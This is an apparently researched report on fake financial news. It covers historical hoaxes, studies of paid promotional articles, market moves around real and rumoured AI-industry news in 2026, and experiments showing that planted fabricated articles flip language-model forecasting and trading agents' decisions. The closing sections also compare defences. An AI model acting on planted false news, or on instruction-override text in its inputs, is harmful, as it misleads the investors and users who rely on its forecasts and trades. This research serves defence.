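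Each of these losses was somebody else's gain, but forgers rarely collect much of the money. Jakob's $241,000 was about 0.2% of the investors' losses, and Craig made $97 from a hoax that cost others $1.5 million. Most of the money went to people who happened to buy during the dip, some of whom may have guessed that the news was false. A forger's profit, or the size of a court's repayment order, is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Somebody who wanted only to cause damage could have caused the same losses without having a trade to hide.

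### Studies of fake financial news

Individual cases can't show the average effect of a false story, so economists have studied collections of articles from financial websites where members of the public write about shares. Their main sample came from an undercover investigation by Rick Pearson, an industry whistle-blower, who found that companies were paying for favourable articles from writers who hid the payment. The SEC prosecuted the scheme. Unlike fabricated announcements, these articles argue a case under a writer's name or pen name and don't claim to come from a company. They do show how investors treat false financial information that isn't presented as official.

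Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019), in *Fake News*, studied 171 fake articles by 20 authors about 47 companies. Over the three days after publication, trading volume rose by more than 50% relative to genuine articles published on the same platform at the same time. Price swings not explained by market-wide movements rose by roughly 40%. Among the smallest tenth of companies, by New York Stock Exchange size groups, share prices rose by an average of 8% over six months, then lost all of that gain over the following year and ended 2.5% below where they had begun. The researchers also found signs that company insiders had positioned themselves to profit from the rise.

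Because a sample of 171 is small, the same authors also ran software that looks for linguistic signs of deception on 203,545 articles from the website Seeking Alpha and 147,916 from its competitor Motley Fool. The software could not confidently classify most of them, but it marked 2.8% as fake. The price patterns around those articles were similar but much weaker. Prices rose temporarily at the smallest firms, and there was no effect on large ones.

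The extra trading was concentrated in the smallest firms and was larger where private individuals owned more of the shares. *Fake News in Financial Markets*, an earlier version of the study by Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, also includes volatile firms and firms with little press coverage among the most affected. Large companies have more analysts following them and more traders willing to bet against a price that looks wrong. But the paid promoters worked only for small firms, so the finding that large firms are unaffected depends on articles that software marked as fake, which is a much less certain label.

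*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* (Clarke, Chen, Du and Hu, 2021) uses Seeking Alpha data to examine attention and prices around the same crackdown. Fake articles attracted significantly more attention than a control group of legitimate ones. They had more page views, more unique visitors and more people reading to the end, according to a summary of the research in Advisor Perspectives (2018). Readers who left comments showed no ability to spot the fakes and the site's editors showed only a modest ability, although a machine learning program could identify them from their language. Even so, Clarke and colleagues conclude that the market "appears to price fake news correctly". Trading volume rose less around fake articles than around legitimate ones, and prices moved less too.

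Kogan and colleagues found more trading after a fake article than after a genuine one, while Clarke and colleagues found less, possibly because the two teams chose different comparison articles. Moss, in *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*, interprets Kogan's team's results as showing that investors react as strongly to fake financial news as to real news, which is hard to reconcile with a market that discounts fake news. Neither team found that readers could recognise the fakes. If the market did discount them, it may be because a few well-informed traders set the price, or because investors were somewhat suspicious of everything on such sites.

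Moss also describes a false article about a vulnerable company, the farmland owner Farmland Partners. In 2018 a pseudonymous author on Seeking Alpha alleged that the company might have made up much of its earnings and was at risk of insolvency. The company called the claims false, but its shares still dropped by about 40%. The people behind the report had bet beforehand that the shares would fall, according to University of Colorado Boulder's (2025) summary of Moss's research. Emulex and Muddy Waters could end the hoaxes against them by disowning a statement made in their names, but Farmland Partners had to persuade investors that its accounts were honest, which takes much longer.

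The most relevant result for AI may be that, once the fraud became public, people lost trust in the kind of channel that had carried it but not in other channels. After the SEC's investigation was announced, trading in response to articles on these sites fell, even when the articles were honest. Kogan and colleagues first put the drop at 5.2% for all news on the platforms, with larger effects for small firms. In the journal version, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) estimate that volume fell by 23.5% for small firms. Trading in response to Motley Fool articles also fell, although the investigation hadn't covered that site. Reactions to newspaper articles, company press releases and regulatory filings did not change.

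### Do markets see through fake news?

These cases can't show how often forged announcements move prices, because people tend to remember the hoaxes that did, and regulators are more likely to prosecute those that caused losses. Seven prominent fakes in 24 years are equally consistent with a few attempts that usually succeeded and with thousands that went unnoticed. Craig's is the only case with a record of attempts, though a small one, that includes failures as well as successes, because the SEC listed all three of his targets. He moved two prices and failed to move the third. Even this record is skewed toward success, because the SEC noticed him through the two hoaxes that worked.

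Among the famous cases, forgeries clearly moved the share prices of Emulex, Audience and Sarepta by double-digit percentages. The Lilly tweet, a worldwide joke about a very large company, had no clear effect on the share price, which agrees with the event studies on company size. But the 2025 headline moved the whole American stock market, because it concerned a policy that affected nearly every company and investors were already desperate for a sign of it. A market's size protects it much better against an implausible or unimportant claim than against a plausible one that affects nearly every company.

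How fast people can check a claim probably matters as much as size. Reporters are always at the White House, so they could check the claim about it quickly, and the Dow had stopped falling within three minutes. Traders needed Emulex to tell them whether its chief executive had resigned, and it was barely past 7 am in California, where the company was based, when the news service ran its headline. Sarepta doesn't fit this explanation, since its shares recovered most of their fall long before the company commented. Checking whether an AI developer has secretly resumed work on a paused model would be more like checking the Emulex claim, except that outsiders would have less reason to accept the company's denial.

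Much of the apparent conflict between the cases and the studies comes from the time scales they use. Kogan's team measured volume over three days and prices over months. The Emulex hoax barely shows up on that scale because the shares had made up the whole 16-minute fall by the close, even though investors had traded at the wrong price that morning. Similarly, a researcher with only daily closing prices would see that the Dow finished higher on 23 April 2013 and conclude that investors had ignored a report of bombs at the White House.

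## How have markets reacted to true and false news about AI developers?

Investors who believe a forged statement will trade on it as if it were genuine, at least until someone exposes it. The price moves that followed real statements about AI in 2026 therefore show roughly how far a forger could move prices. The effects of false stories about AI developers are harder to measure. The clearest forgery, a 2023 notice of an investment in OpenAI, concerned two companies without listed shares. The most widely repeated rumour, in November 2026, spread while Anthropic's shares were already rising.

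### The calls for a slowdown in September

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September, when stock markets were closed. Altman agreed on X the same day and wrote that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators, as Sunil (2026) reports in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*. Musk agreed too. Traders in Tokyo and Seoul had the first chance to react on Monday morning.

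Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and one of OpenAI's biggest backers, fell by as much as 13.2% after the market opened. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), in *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026), gives this figure from Reuters, along with falls of up to 9.8% for the Japanese memory chip maker Kioxia, 5.3% for South Korea's SK Hynix and 3.7% for both Samsung and Tokyo Electron. Asian shares as a whole were mixed that day, according to an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, *Asian are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (2026), so investors were selling companies that depend on AI spending rather than shares in general.

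The selling then spread to Europe and the United States. In early European trading, ASML, which makes chip-making equipment, lost more than 5%, Infineon more than 7% and Nokia around 8%. By early afternoon in New York, Micron was down about 7%, Intel 6% and Nvidia more than 3%, while Amazon and other big buyers of chips were down only slightly.

Share prices in Seoul fell further during the day. SK Hynix closed more than 6% down, and Samsung, which the Associated Press had earlier reported down 2.8%, closed more than 4% down. SoftBank recovered slightly but was still down about 10%. Shares in Emulex and Audience had recovered after a denial, but there was nothing to deny on 14 September because Amodei, Altman and Musk had meant what they wrote.

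The fall of almost 10% in a chip maker's share price was not necessarily an overreaction, even though Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training. A simple formula values a share at D/(r − g), where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the rate at which they expect dividends to grow. With r at 10% and g at 6%, the share is worth 25 times D. If investors lower g to 5.6%, it is worth about 22.7 times D, or 9% less. A slowdown too mild to show up in next year's chip orders could therefore justify a fall of that size if investors expected it to last.

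SoftBank is the most quoted example from that day, but it is probably the worst measure of how the slowdown talk affected markets. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not offer shares to the public this year, partly because of safety concerns, so SoftBank would have to wait longer to turn its stake into cash. Around the same time, Bloomberg reported that SoftBank had borrowed $11.87 billion for OpenAI, more than the $10 billion it had sought (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). Kioxia and SK Hynix are better measures, but even for them, Amodei's comments were not the only news. Anthropic had published a report the week before on customers who used Claude for cyberattacks and weapons development, and one of its researchers had resigned with a public warning.

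Investors sold despite some weekend news that should have lifted prices. Sunil's outlet, The American Bazaar, had reported on Sunday that Nvidia was considering a $10 billion investment in Anthropic's planned share sale, and Trump had played down the risks of AI the same day.

A forger could not have copied this sequence. The genuine essay came out on a Saturday, Altman and Musk, both competitors, endorsed it within hours, and traders had more than a day to read it. If a forgery had come out at the same time, Amodei could have disowned it before anyone in Tokyo could sell. Traders would have no time to read or check a forgery released during trading hours, but it would also lack those endorsements.

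The Asian morning would be a good time for such a forgery. When the Tokyo market opens on a Monday in September, it is 5 p.m. on Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. OpenAI has no listed shares, so a forgery about it would affect the share prices of its investors and suppliers, who may know no more than the traders do. SoftBank, unlike Emulex, could not refute the forgery by itself.

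### A product announcement and a hypothetical memo in February

Seven months earlier, two different pieces of writing had pushed down share prices in the same week. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* reports that IBM's shares fell 13% after an Anthropic announcement about legacy code, the old software that many large organisations still depend on. IBM earns money by running and modernising such systems. The announcement was real and came from a possible competitor, so investors had an ordinary reason to ask whether IBM's customers might leave.

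The other text was a 7,000-word memo that went viral. It described a hypothetical future in which companies rush to replace their workers with AI tools, and competition then drives down the price of the tools. Shares of DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Mastercard, all mentioned in the memo, fell by 4% or more. Nobody had announced anything or claimed that any of it had happened.

The memo's readers may have learned something from its argument, or they may have sold because they expected other readers to sell. Axios names four companies whose shares fell but doesn't say how many others the memo mentioned or how their shares did, so the four may be the worst cases. The market was also volatile that week for other reasons, including IBM's fall. Still, if a scenario labelled as hypothetical can lower a large payments company's share price by 4%, a forger may not need to invent a very dramatic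 event. A false but modest product announcement in the name of a leading AI developer might be enough to move prices if it concerned an industry that investors were already nervous about.

Axios also gives a reason why nobody calms such episodes quickly. According to the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, banks want to stay in favour with AI companies to win work on their share sales and other deals, and bank analysts have said little about their doubts. Investors turn to independent writers instead. When a strange claim about an AI company appears, investors have fewer people to ask, because the banks that know the company best have an interest in not embarrassing it.

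### The false OpenAI investor of 2023

In 2023 a false press release appeared on the London Stock Exchange's news page, announcing that Ripplewood, an American private equity firm, had invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Ripplewood's founder, Tim Collins, called the notice illegal and said the firm had contacted the authorities.

The forger got the notice published by fooling a distributor, as with Emulex 23 years earlier, without having to break into the exchange's systems. City A.M.'s *Vetting fail allows $1bn OpenAI hoax onto regulated news service* traces the notice to EQS, a German company that distributes financial news and supplies the exchange's page, and whose vetting failed to catch the hoax. EQS told the exchange about the problem, and the exchange deleted the notice. EQS also deactivated the account of the user who had submitted it and told The Telegraph that it was not responsible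 for the content.

The exchange described the notice as a "non-regulatory press release". The distinction matters to the exchange because the law requires listed companies to make regulated announcements, but it probably matters less to readers who see both kinds of notice on the same page. City A.M. put "regulated news service" in its headline.

After the notice was deleted from one page, a copy was still on AccessWire, another press release service, when Gizmodo reported the hoax. Gizmodo's *Fake Claim That OpenAI Has a New Billion Dollar Investor* quotes the notice as mentioning an "AI-supported investment opportunity" that would be user-friendly and help investors optimise their portfolios. This reads like an advertisement to small savers, not a private equity firm's announcement of a deal. The forger may have wanted a link on a respectable site to show to victims of an investment fraud,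 rather than to move share prices.

Neither OpenAI nor Ripplewood had listed shares, so the case doesn't show how strongly traders would have reacted to the notice. It does show that a forged claim about a leading AI developer could get past a newswire's checks.

### How the RSA rumour spread

RSA encryption protects much internet traffic, including online banking. Each user publishes a very large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who could work out the primes could read the user's messages. In RSA-2048 the published number has 617 digits, and no known method can factor it on existing computers in a practical time. In late November 2026, people on social media began to claim that an AI laboratory had found such a method.

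The claim was a rumour with no forged document behind it, and its best evidence was a real but nearly empty web page. Each post's identification number on X includes the time of posting, so the main posts can be dated to the minute. At 3:29 am New York time on Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, shared a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a body of 21 experts from universities including MIT and Stanford. The page referred to a forthcoming statement that "has not been published yet" (Tangermann 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*).

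By 9 am, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a professor of cryptography at MIT, was describing a steady stream of speculation about AI laboratories breaking cryptography. At 12:40 pm, Musk replied to a claim that a frontier laboratory might have cracked RSA-2048, saying he had "heard this from a few people". Musk runs one of those laboratories, so some readers probably thought he was in a position to know. But his remark was hearsay, and the people he heard it from may have been reading the same posts as everyone else.

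Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who created the encrypted chat program Cryptocat, contradicted the rumour at 5:57 am on Monday 30 November. He wrote that he had a copy of a result that Anthropic planned to publish that week, that it was very significant, and that it did not concern RSA. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, adds that a US government source described the work to New Scientist as theoretical, and that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said it would not threaten today's encryption.

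Kobeissi's post did not settle the matter. Later that morning Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told Reuters that its cryptographers were "reviewing the matter intensively" and that it would give no assessment until they had finished. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) carried the Reuters report, which added that no AI laboratory had made the claim and that experts were sceptical. The agency had said only that it was reviewing the claim, as one would expect of a national cybersecurity agency, but Tangermann's headline described it as warning that RSA may have been cracked, which made its caution look like support for the rumour.

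Three people told Reuters the same day that Anthropic was preparing an announcement on post-quantum encryption, meaning methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Tangermann's *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (2026) names the likely subject as lattice-based cryptography, a family of such methods that does not depend on factoring. So by Monday afternoon a careful reader could have inferred that the real news was probably about something else. Parekh's *AI: The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic* (2026) reports that other people were telling each other online to fill water jugs and print their documents.

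Anthropic made no public comment until it published the research on Monday evening. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Anthropic: Keine Gefahr durch Schwächen in Verschlüsselung* (2026) that the company's AI had found weaknesses in some advanced encryption methods and that the company stressed there was no danger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) concluded that the main result, an algorithm for quantum computers, did not break the American post-quantum standards, although the panel expected the attack to improve.

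None of this proved that RSA-2048 was safe. Anyone who could break it could prove this by factoring a single public number of that size, but no laboratory can prove that it is unable to break it. The rumour was also not about a named laboratory, so in its paper Anthropic could answer only for itself.

### Why did Anthropic's shares rise?

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 each. They fell below that price within days, during a wider retreat in technology shares, and then recovered quickly. On Monday 30 November they rose 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports Monday's closing price and the previous week's low. Together, Monday's close and the percentage rise imply that the shares closed at about $91.88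 on Friday.

| Time in New York | Share price | Change from Friday's close | What people could know by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low of the previous week | $73.85 | −20% | Not linked to any one report |
| Friday 27 November, close | about $91.90 | – | Early talk of a secret cryptographic result |
| Monday, opening | $96.63 | +5% | Weis's link, Musk's remark, Kobeissi's denial that it concerned RSA |
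| Monday, by 1:27 pm | $102.32 | +11% | The German review, Amodei's new regulatory proposal |
| Monday, close | $106.45 | +16% | Reports that the result was theoretical |

Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (2026) links the rise to the rumour, while allowing that many factors were at work. The rumour is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the shares had already gained more than $18 of their $32.60 recovery before Monday. They rose about 11% on Friday alone, during a rally that was taking the S&P 500 towards its best week in three years, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic Shares Jump 11% Back Above $83 IPO Price*. The article also mentions that two brokers had set target prices of $120 and $135. A 16% rise in a share that has just moved 11% in a day is much weaker evidence of a special cause than the same rise would be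 for SoftBank or IBM.

Amodei's second essay on pacing, which proposed legislation, came out on the same Monday and is another possible reason for the rise in Anthropic's shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) reports both events without claiming that one caused the other. Investors might have liked the proposal because new rules would burden Anthropic's smaller competitors more than Anthropic itself. In September, though, a call to slow AI had sent AI shares down. On 30 November, when Altman and Brockman were also proposing limits, chip shares rose and the Nasdaq Composite index gained 1.45%. Either investors no longer took pacing to mean fewer chips, or other news mattered more to them that day.

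Traders don't seem to have believed that RSA was broken. If a confirmed break would lower the S&P 500 by 10%, which seems modest for a failure of the encryption behind online banking, then a 5% chance of one should have lowered it by about 0.5%. Instead the index rose 0.64%, and even the Dow, whose members include large banks, rose 0.09%. Shares linked to cryptocurrencies fell, which fits a fear of broken encryption, but bitcoin had been falling for weeks and does not use RSA for its signatures.

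A milder explanation is that investors took the rumour as a sign of what Anthropic's models could do. Kobeissi had written that the result seemed to come entirely from prompting Claude, so an investor who never believed the RSA story could still have concluded, correctly, that the company had something impressive. This would also explain why the gain lasted. The shares were at $119.68 by early Thursday afternoon, after touching a record $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

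By then traders had different news to react to. On 2 December US agencies, including the National Security Agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use", and urged a faster move to new methods. The agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat (Stone, 2026, *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*). Britain's cybersecurity agency said these findings were separate from Anthropic's lattice research (The Record, December 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*).

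The day after the US statement, shares in the cybersecurity companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 14%, and those of F5, which sells network security equipment, rose 18%. Parekh also reports that cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion in value in a day. These moves were larger than any on 30 November outside Anthropic's own shares, but they followed an official statement that carried the NSA's authority. Adding them to the rumour's price effect would overstate the influence of an anonymous claim.

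### Do the laboratories profit from scares?

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, argued in The New York Times that the RSA panic followed a familiar pattern. In Parekh's account, she compares it with the alarm in July over a badly monitored experiment with AI agents, and with the technology outages in November, which some people blamed on AI hackers but which turned out to involve old, brittle software. After each scare, she writes, the leading laboratories call for pacing the frontier. She favours regulation but thinks the proposed rules would mostly hurt the laboratories' competitors without making anyone safer.

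Tufekci's narrower complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that Anthropic could have ended the rumour with one post but kept quiet while its shares rose. She says companies profit from these scares but does not claim she can prove that they engineer them. Parekh, who leans towards her view, adds that the warnings feed demands for rules that protect the largest companies. Tufekci also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without waiting for a law, since they are the frontier. She notes that Anthropic did slow down for six weeks, while calling for a law that would impose a slowdown of 60 to 90 days on everyone.

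In October, Alexander (2026) answered the general charge that companies warn of catastrophe to raise their share prices in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that scaring the public would be a very stupid way to sell a product. The market falls of 14 September support him on that last point, although Anthropic had no listed shares at the time.

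These arguments are about sincerity, and a company can be sincere and still benefit from a panic. They don't answer Tufekci's point about silence. One answer to it is that a post from Anthropic might not have ended the rumour. Kobeissi had already said publicly that the result had nothing to do with RSA, but the German agency's review still made news hours later. A denial from Anthropic would have carried more weight than his, but Anthropic could not have spoken for OpenAI, Google or a laboratory in China. Posts claiming a break of RSA-2048 circulated again after the official statement of 2 December, when Anthropic's paper was already public.

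A blanket denial might also have been untrue. By 2 December, AI companies had told the government about findings that affected cryptography in use, and the agencies' statement that day did not name the companies or the methods. If Anthropic was one of them, it could honestly have denied breaking RSA only if its findings concerned other methods, and people would then have asked what it *had* broken. Kobeissi held back for a smaller reason, as a courtesy to authors who were about to publish.

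Anthropic could still have posted a short, harmless sentence on Sunday saying that its forthcoming paper did not concern RSA. Kobeissi posted almost exactly that without giving the research away. One of Anthropic's own engineers had first drawn attention to the empty page, so the company had some responsibility to address the speculation. Tufekci seems right that this silence was a choice and that it did Anthropic no harm. It is much less clear whether Anthropic gained anything from it, because there were many other reasons to buy the shares that day.

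Parekh also describes a case that doesn't involve an AI lab. Shares in Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, rose after its chief executive, Matthew Prince, made ominous late-night remarks on the Wednesday of that week. The remarks were his own, but they were misleading and turned out to concern the timing of an update first planned for 2029.

### What carries over to a forgery

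The RSA rumour is a poor measure of how far a forged announcement on the same subject would move prices, because it has no exact starting time. People heard it at different times from about Friday onwards, so any price change over the following days also reflects other events. The Emulex forgery had a known beginning and end, so its effect can be measured. Anthropic's shares had no comparable moment when the claim was exposed as false, and the RSA claim faded and came back without being disproved.

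A forged claim of this kind would also have an unclear effect on prices. News that Anthropic had broken RSA would hurt banks badly but might improve Anthropic's reputation until lawsuits followed. A forged report of a resignation or fraud investigation would push prices in an obvious direction. Someone forging AI news for profit would do better to fake news of a slowdown, since the falls in September showed which shares investors sell when they believe such news.

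The response to the rumour gives some idea of who would take a forgery seriously. The German agency had its cryptographers investigate an unsourced claim from social media, eleven days after raising its assessment of the threat to IT systems to "tense to critical". Local television stations covered the story, and several governments put out statements. People had spent the month reading about outages and hacked supermarket fridges, so a break in encryption seemed like a plausible next step. A document that appeared to come from Anthropic would have been more credible to the same audience.

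The empty page was the riskiest part of the episode. For more than a day and a half, many people knew who would publish a statement about AI and cryptography, and where, but not what it would contain. Anyone could have circulated a screenshot of the page with a false statement filled in. The review group was new and few readers had heard of it, so they would have had no earlier statements to compare with the fake, and some would already have decided what the group was going to announce.

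## How easily does invented news mislead AI trading and forecasting systems?

Language models that forecast events or trade shares are now among the first to process a forged announcement. Older trading programs mostly scan headlines for signals, while a language model processes the whole article and infers what it implies for the forecast or trade.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) describes how a typical forecasting system uses news. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether Tether, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, will become insolvent that year. The model writes several search queries, and a search program returns the 20 articles that match them best. The model scores each article for relevance from 1 to 6, keeps the highest-scoring ones and summarises them. It then makes several separate probability forecasts, and the system reports the median.

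A trading agent does much the same but ends with an order. The one in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) receives a share's recent prices, a list of what the agent owns, the money it can spend and a block of news. It returns buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares.

A model's own knowledge ends when its developers finish collecting its training data, so it can check later news only against other articles. Lu and Zhang's basic system does not check whether an article is true. It gave false articles an average relevance score of 5.8, against 3.4 for genuine ones, because the researchers had written the false articles to fit the question. In the Tether case, the system's estimate of the probability that Tether would become insolvent rose from 15% to 95% after the researchers added five invented articles, but Tether remained solvent.

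Across 500 such questions, one false article pushed 56% of the forecasts it opposed to the other side of 50%. About 12% of forecasts crossed that line anyway between two runs of the same system. The systems, built on small open models, were also poor forecasters, which may have made them unusually easy to mislead. With news search, their Brier scores (the average squared error of a probability forecast, where lower is better) were between 0.18 and 0.25, while always answering "15%" would have scored 0.127.

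### One false article against one genuine article

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested stronger models from five companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. They asked 183 questions about share returns and 308 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, sports matches and economic figures. For each question, an AI model wrote one false news report supporting a direction the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers searched for real reports of each invented event to make sure it had not happened.

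In the first test, the false article appeared at the top of five news passages. Of the forecasts that had originally pointed the other way, 82% switched to the article's side on the share questions and 74% on the prediction-market questions. Some of this switching was due to chance, since 17% of the opposing share forecasts also switched when re-run without the false article. Sports forecasts switched least often, at 51%, and political ones most often, at 88%.

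A genuine recent article in the same position changed 22% of decisions on shares, against 64% for the false one. On the prediction-market questions, the figures were 17% and 52%. Each false article reported an event invented to settle the question, while the genuine ones were simply news that the system hadn't already found, so the gap doesn't show that falsehood itself persuades models. In one run, an invented story about a large regulatory fine turned a forecast for Disney's shares from a 1.4% rise into a 2.4% fall. News of a real fine might rightly have done the same. The comparison does show that adding just any new document isn't enough to move the forecast this far.

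Zhang and Stadie's instructions warned the models that the evidence might be unreliable, but the models questioned whether the event in the false report was real in only 4–6% of their explanations.

The researchers then asked four of the models whether each passage, read alone, was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. At those rates, if ten passages in every thousand were false, the models would flag all ten along with about 450 true ones, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be false. The models did much better when told that exactly one of five passages was false, picking the right one in 94% of cases, but a system in real use wouldn't have that information.

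### Two false articles that disagree

Someone who wanted only to make a forecast useless might publish two false stories pointing in opposite directions. On 41 questions, Zhang and Stadie found that the forecast was too small to act on 68% of the time with no false article, about 30% of the time with one, and 31% with two opposing ones. One would expect a sensible forecaster to become less certain when the stories conflict.

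Of the models' 614 explanations, 83% mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction. In one case, a model received two invented stories about the chip maker Texas Instruments, one good and one bad. It forecast a 4.0% rise when the good story came first and a 6.5% fall when the bad one did.

### Systems that search for themselves

All these figures are for models that were given the false article directly. When Zhang and Stadie instead added the article to an archive and had a simple system search it, the system found the article in only 17% of runs on a subset of 60 share questions.

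They also rebuilt two more elaborate systems from published descriptions, hedge fund Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and a forecasting system from xAI. (Stadie is also an author of the AIA Forecaster's technical report.) In both, several copies of a model search separately and the system combines their answers. The extra searches made the systems more exposed, because at least one copy found the false article in 88% of the AIA Forecaster's runs and 90% of the xAI system's.

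| Questions | Opposing forecasts that switched, AIA Forecaster | Opposing forecasts that switched, xAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 33% | 41% |
| Sports | 22% | 26% |
| Politics | 63% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 46% | 57% |

Some of these forecasts would have switched without the false article. An ordinary ensemble of eight forecasts reversed 9% of the time when re-run. If the AIA Forecaster reverses about as often, the article explains perhaps 24 of the 33 percentage points on shares.

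The 90% figure probably overstates the danger on the open web, because each archive held about 2,900 to 4,500 passages and a false article competes with far more text in a live search. Zhang and Stadie did not run a live test because it would have meant publishing false financial news.

The AIA Forecaster includes a supervisor, another run of the model that reviews the separate forecasts. In 29% of the runs with a false article, its notes mentioned that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. The supervisor could overrule the average forecast only when it was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

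Checking a system's past accuracy would not reveal the attack either. The simpler systems predicted the direction of share prices correctly 48% of the time without false articles and 52% with them. But their forecasts mostly followed the false articles, so accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point the right way.

### Agents that place orders

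Wang and Saxena had their agent make about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, using GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model released in 2024. In the main comparison, false financial information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time on average, while text that tried to override its instructions changed it 14% of the time. Without false information, the agent repeated its original decision in all 150 re-runs.

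The decisions that changed mostly followed the false news. In a separate set of 990 runs based on invented events, 543 decisions changed, and 474 of those (87%) became exactly the purchase or sale that the news implied. In another 60, false bad news made the agent cancel a planned purchase. Only 9 changed in the direction opposite to the news.

False good news worked more often than false bad news, probably because most of the agents had no shares to sell. In one experiment the researchers gave the agent shares, but it sold them with or without the false news. They therefore couldn't measure whether false bad news makes this agent sell shares it owns, which is the reaction that would matter most after a forged announcement of an AI slowdown.

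Using a more capable model gave limited protection. On a small set of the strongest false items, GPT-4o changed its decision 44% of the time and the later GPT-5 did so 45% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini.

Wang and Saxena also compared ways of organising several agents, using eight shares and counting only changes between buying, selling and holding:

- A single agent changed its decision 75% of the time.
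- In a chain, where a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator and then a trader, the figure was 28%.
- When three specialist analysts reported to an aggregator, which then briefed the trader, it fell to 9%.
- When three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader acted, it was 74%.

The debating analysts had all read the same news, and by the end of the debate the trader saw three of them agreeing. Something similar happened on 7 April 2025, when a Reuters alert seemed to confirm the tariff headline but relied on CNBC, which had not yet found a source for it. The aggregator worked better because it considered the false story alongside the other analysts' assessments and the share's actual price indicators, and passed on a less certain summary.

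It isn't clear that the aggregator can tell false news from true, though. Wang and Saxena tested it on ordinary news, where it traded in only one of the eight shares, and on invented shocks, but not on a genuine shock. A group of agents that doesn't act on one report of a chief executive's arrest might also do nothing when the arrest is real.

### Does a fixed procedure help?

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tracked agents' money over a month instead of counting single decisions. It replayed October's trading in about 100 Nasdaq-100 stocks, gave each agent $5,000 and left out trading costs. The adaptive agent chose its own tools and steps, while the rule-bound agent followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and trading.

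The adaptive agent earned 7.81% without extra news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with false news added. Adding the false stories lowered its return by about six percentage points compared with genuine news alone. Genuine news had already led it to make larger bets, raising its largest holding from an average of 26% of the portfolio to 43%, and with false news added the average was 41%.

With the false stories, the rule-bound agent earned 5.83%. Yan and colleagues call this close to what it earned without them, but their comparison doesn't include a run without false stories. In the paper's other experiments, the undisturbed rule-bound agent earned 0.91% and 0.99%. False news is unlikely to have made the agent about six times as profitable, so the runs probably differed in some other way.

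The rule-bound agent kept its risks small, with an average of only 27% of its money invested and 13% in its largest holding. That would limit the damage from any bad decision, whether or not false news caused it. The protection depended on accurate records, and the agent lost 61% when the researchers falsified its information about what it owned. Publishing a false announcement wouldn't give an outsider the access to the agent's systems needed to do that.

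### What the defences cost

The first three rows below come from Zhang and Stadie and the last two from Wang and Saxena. The middle column gives the share of forecasts or decisions that false news changed, so the two groups of rows aren't directly comparable.

| Defence | Without it → with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A model removes passages it judges false | 74% → 23% | Removes 34% of genuine passages |
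| Eight forecasts from separate parts of the archive, with the median reported | 82% → 14% | Changes 21% of ordinary decisions, against 9% for a plain re-run |
| Both together, against four false articles | 33% → 11% | Changes 29% of ordinary decisions; 48 model calls per forecast |
| Specialist analysts reporting to an aggregator | 75% → 9% | Extra model calls; response to genuine shocks unknown |
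| A cautious trading setting instead of an aggressive one | 70% → 28% | Not measured |

The filter removed 47% of the fresh genuine articles, the most useful material, because true and invented reports of something new look alike to a model that cannot check them. A trader who used it would be safer from forged announcements but would react more slowly to real ones.

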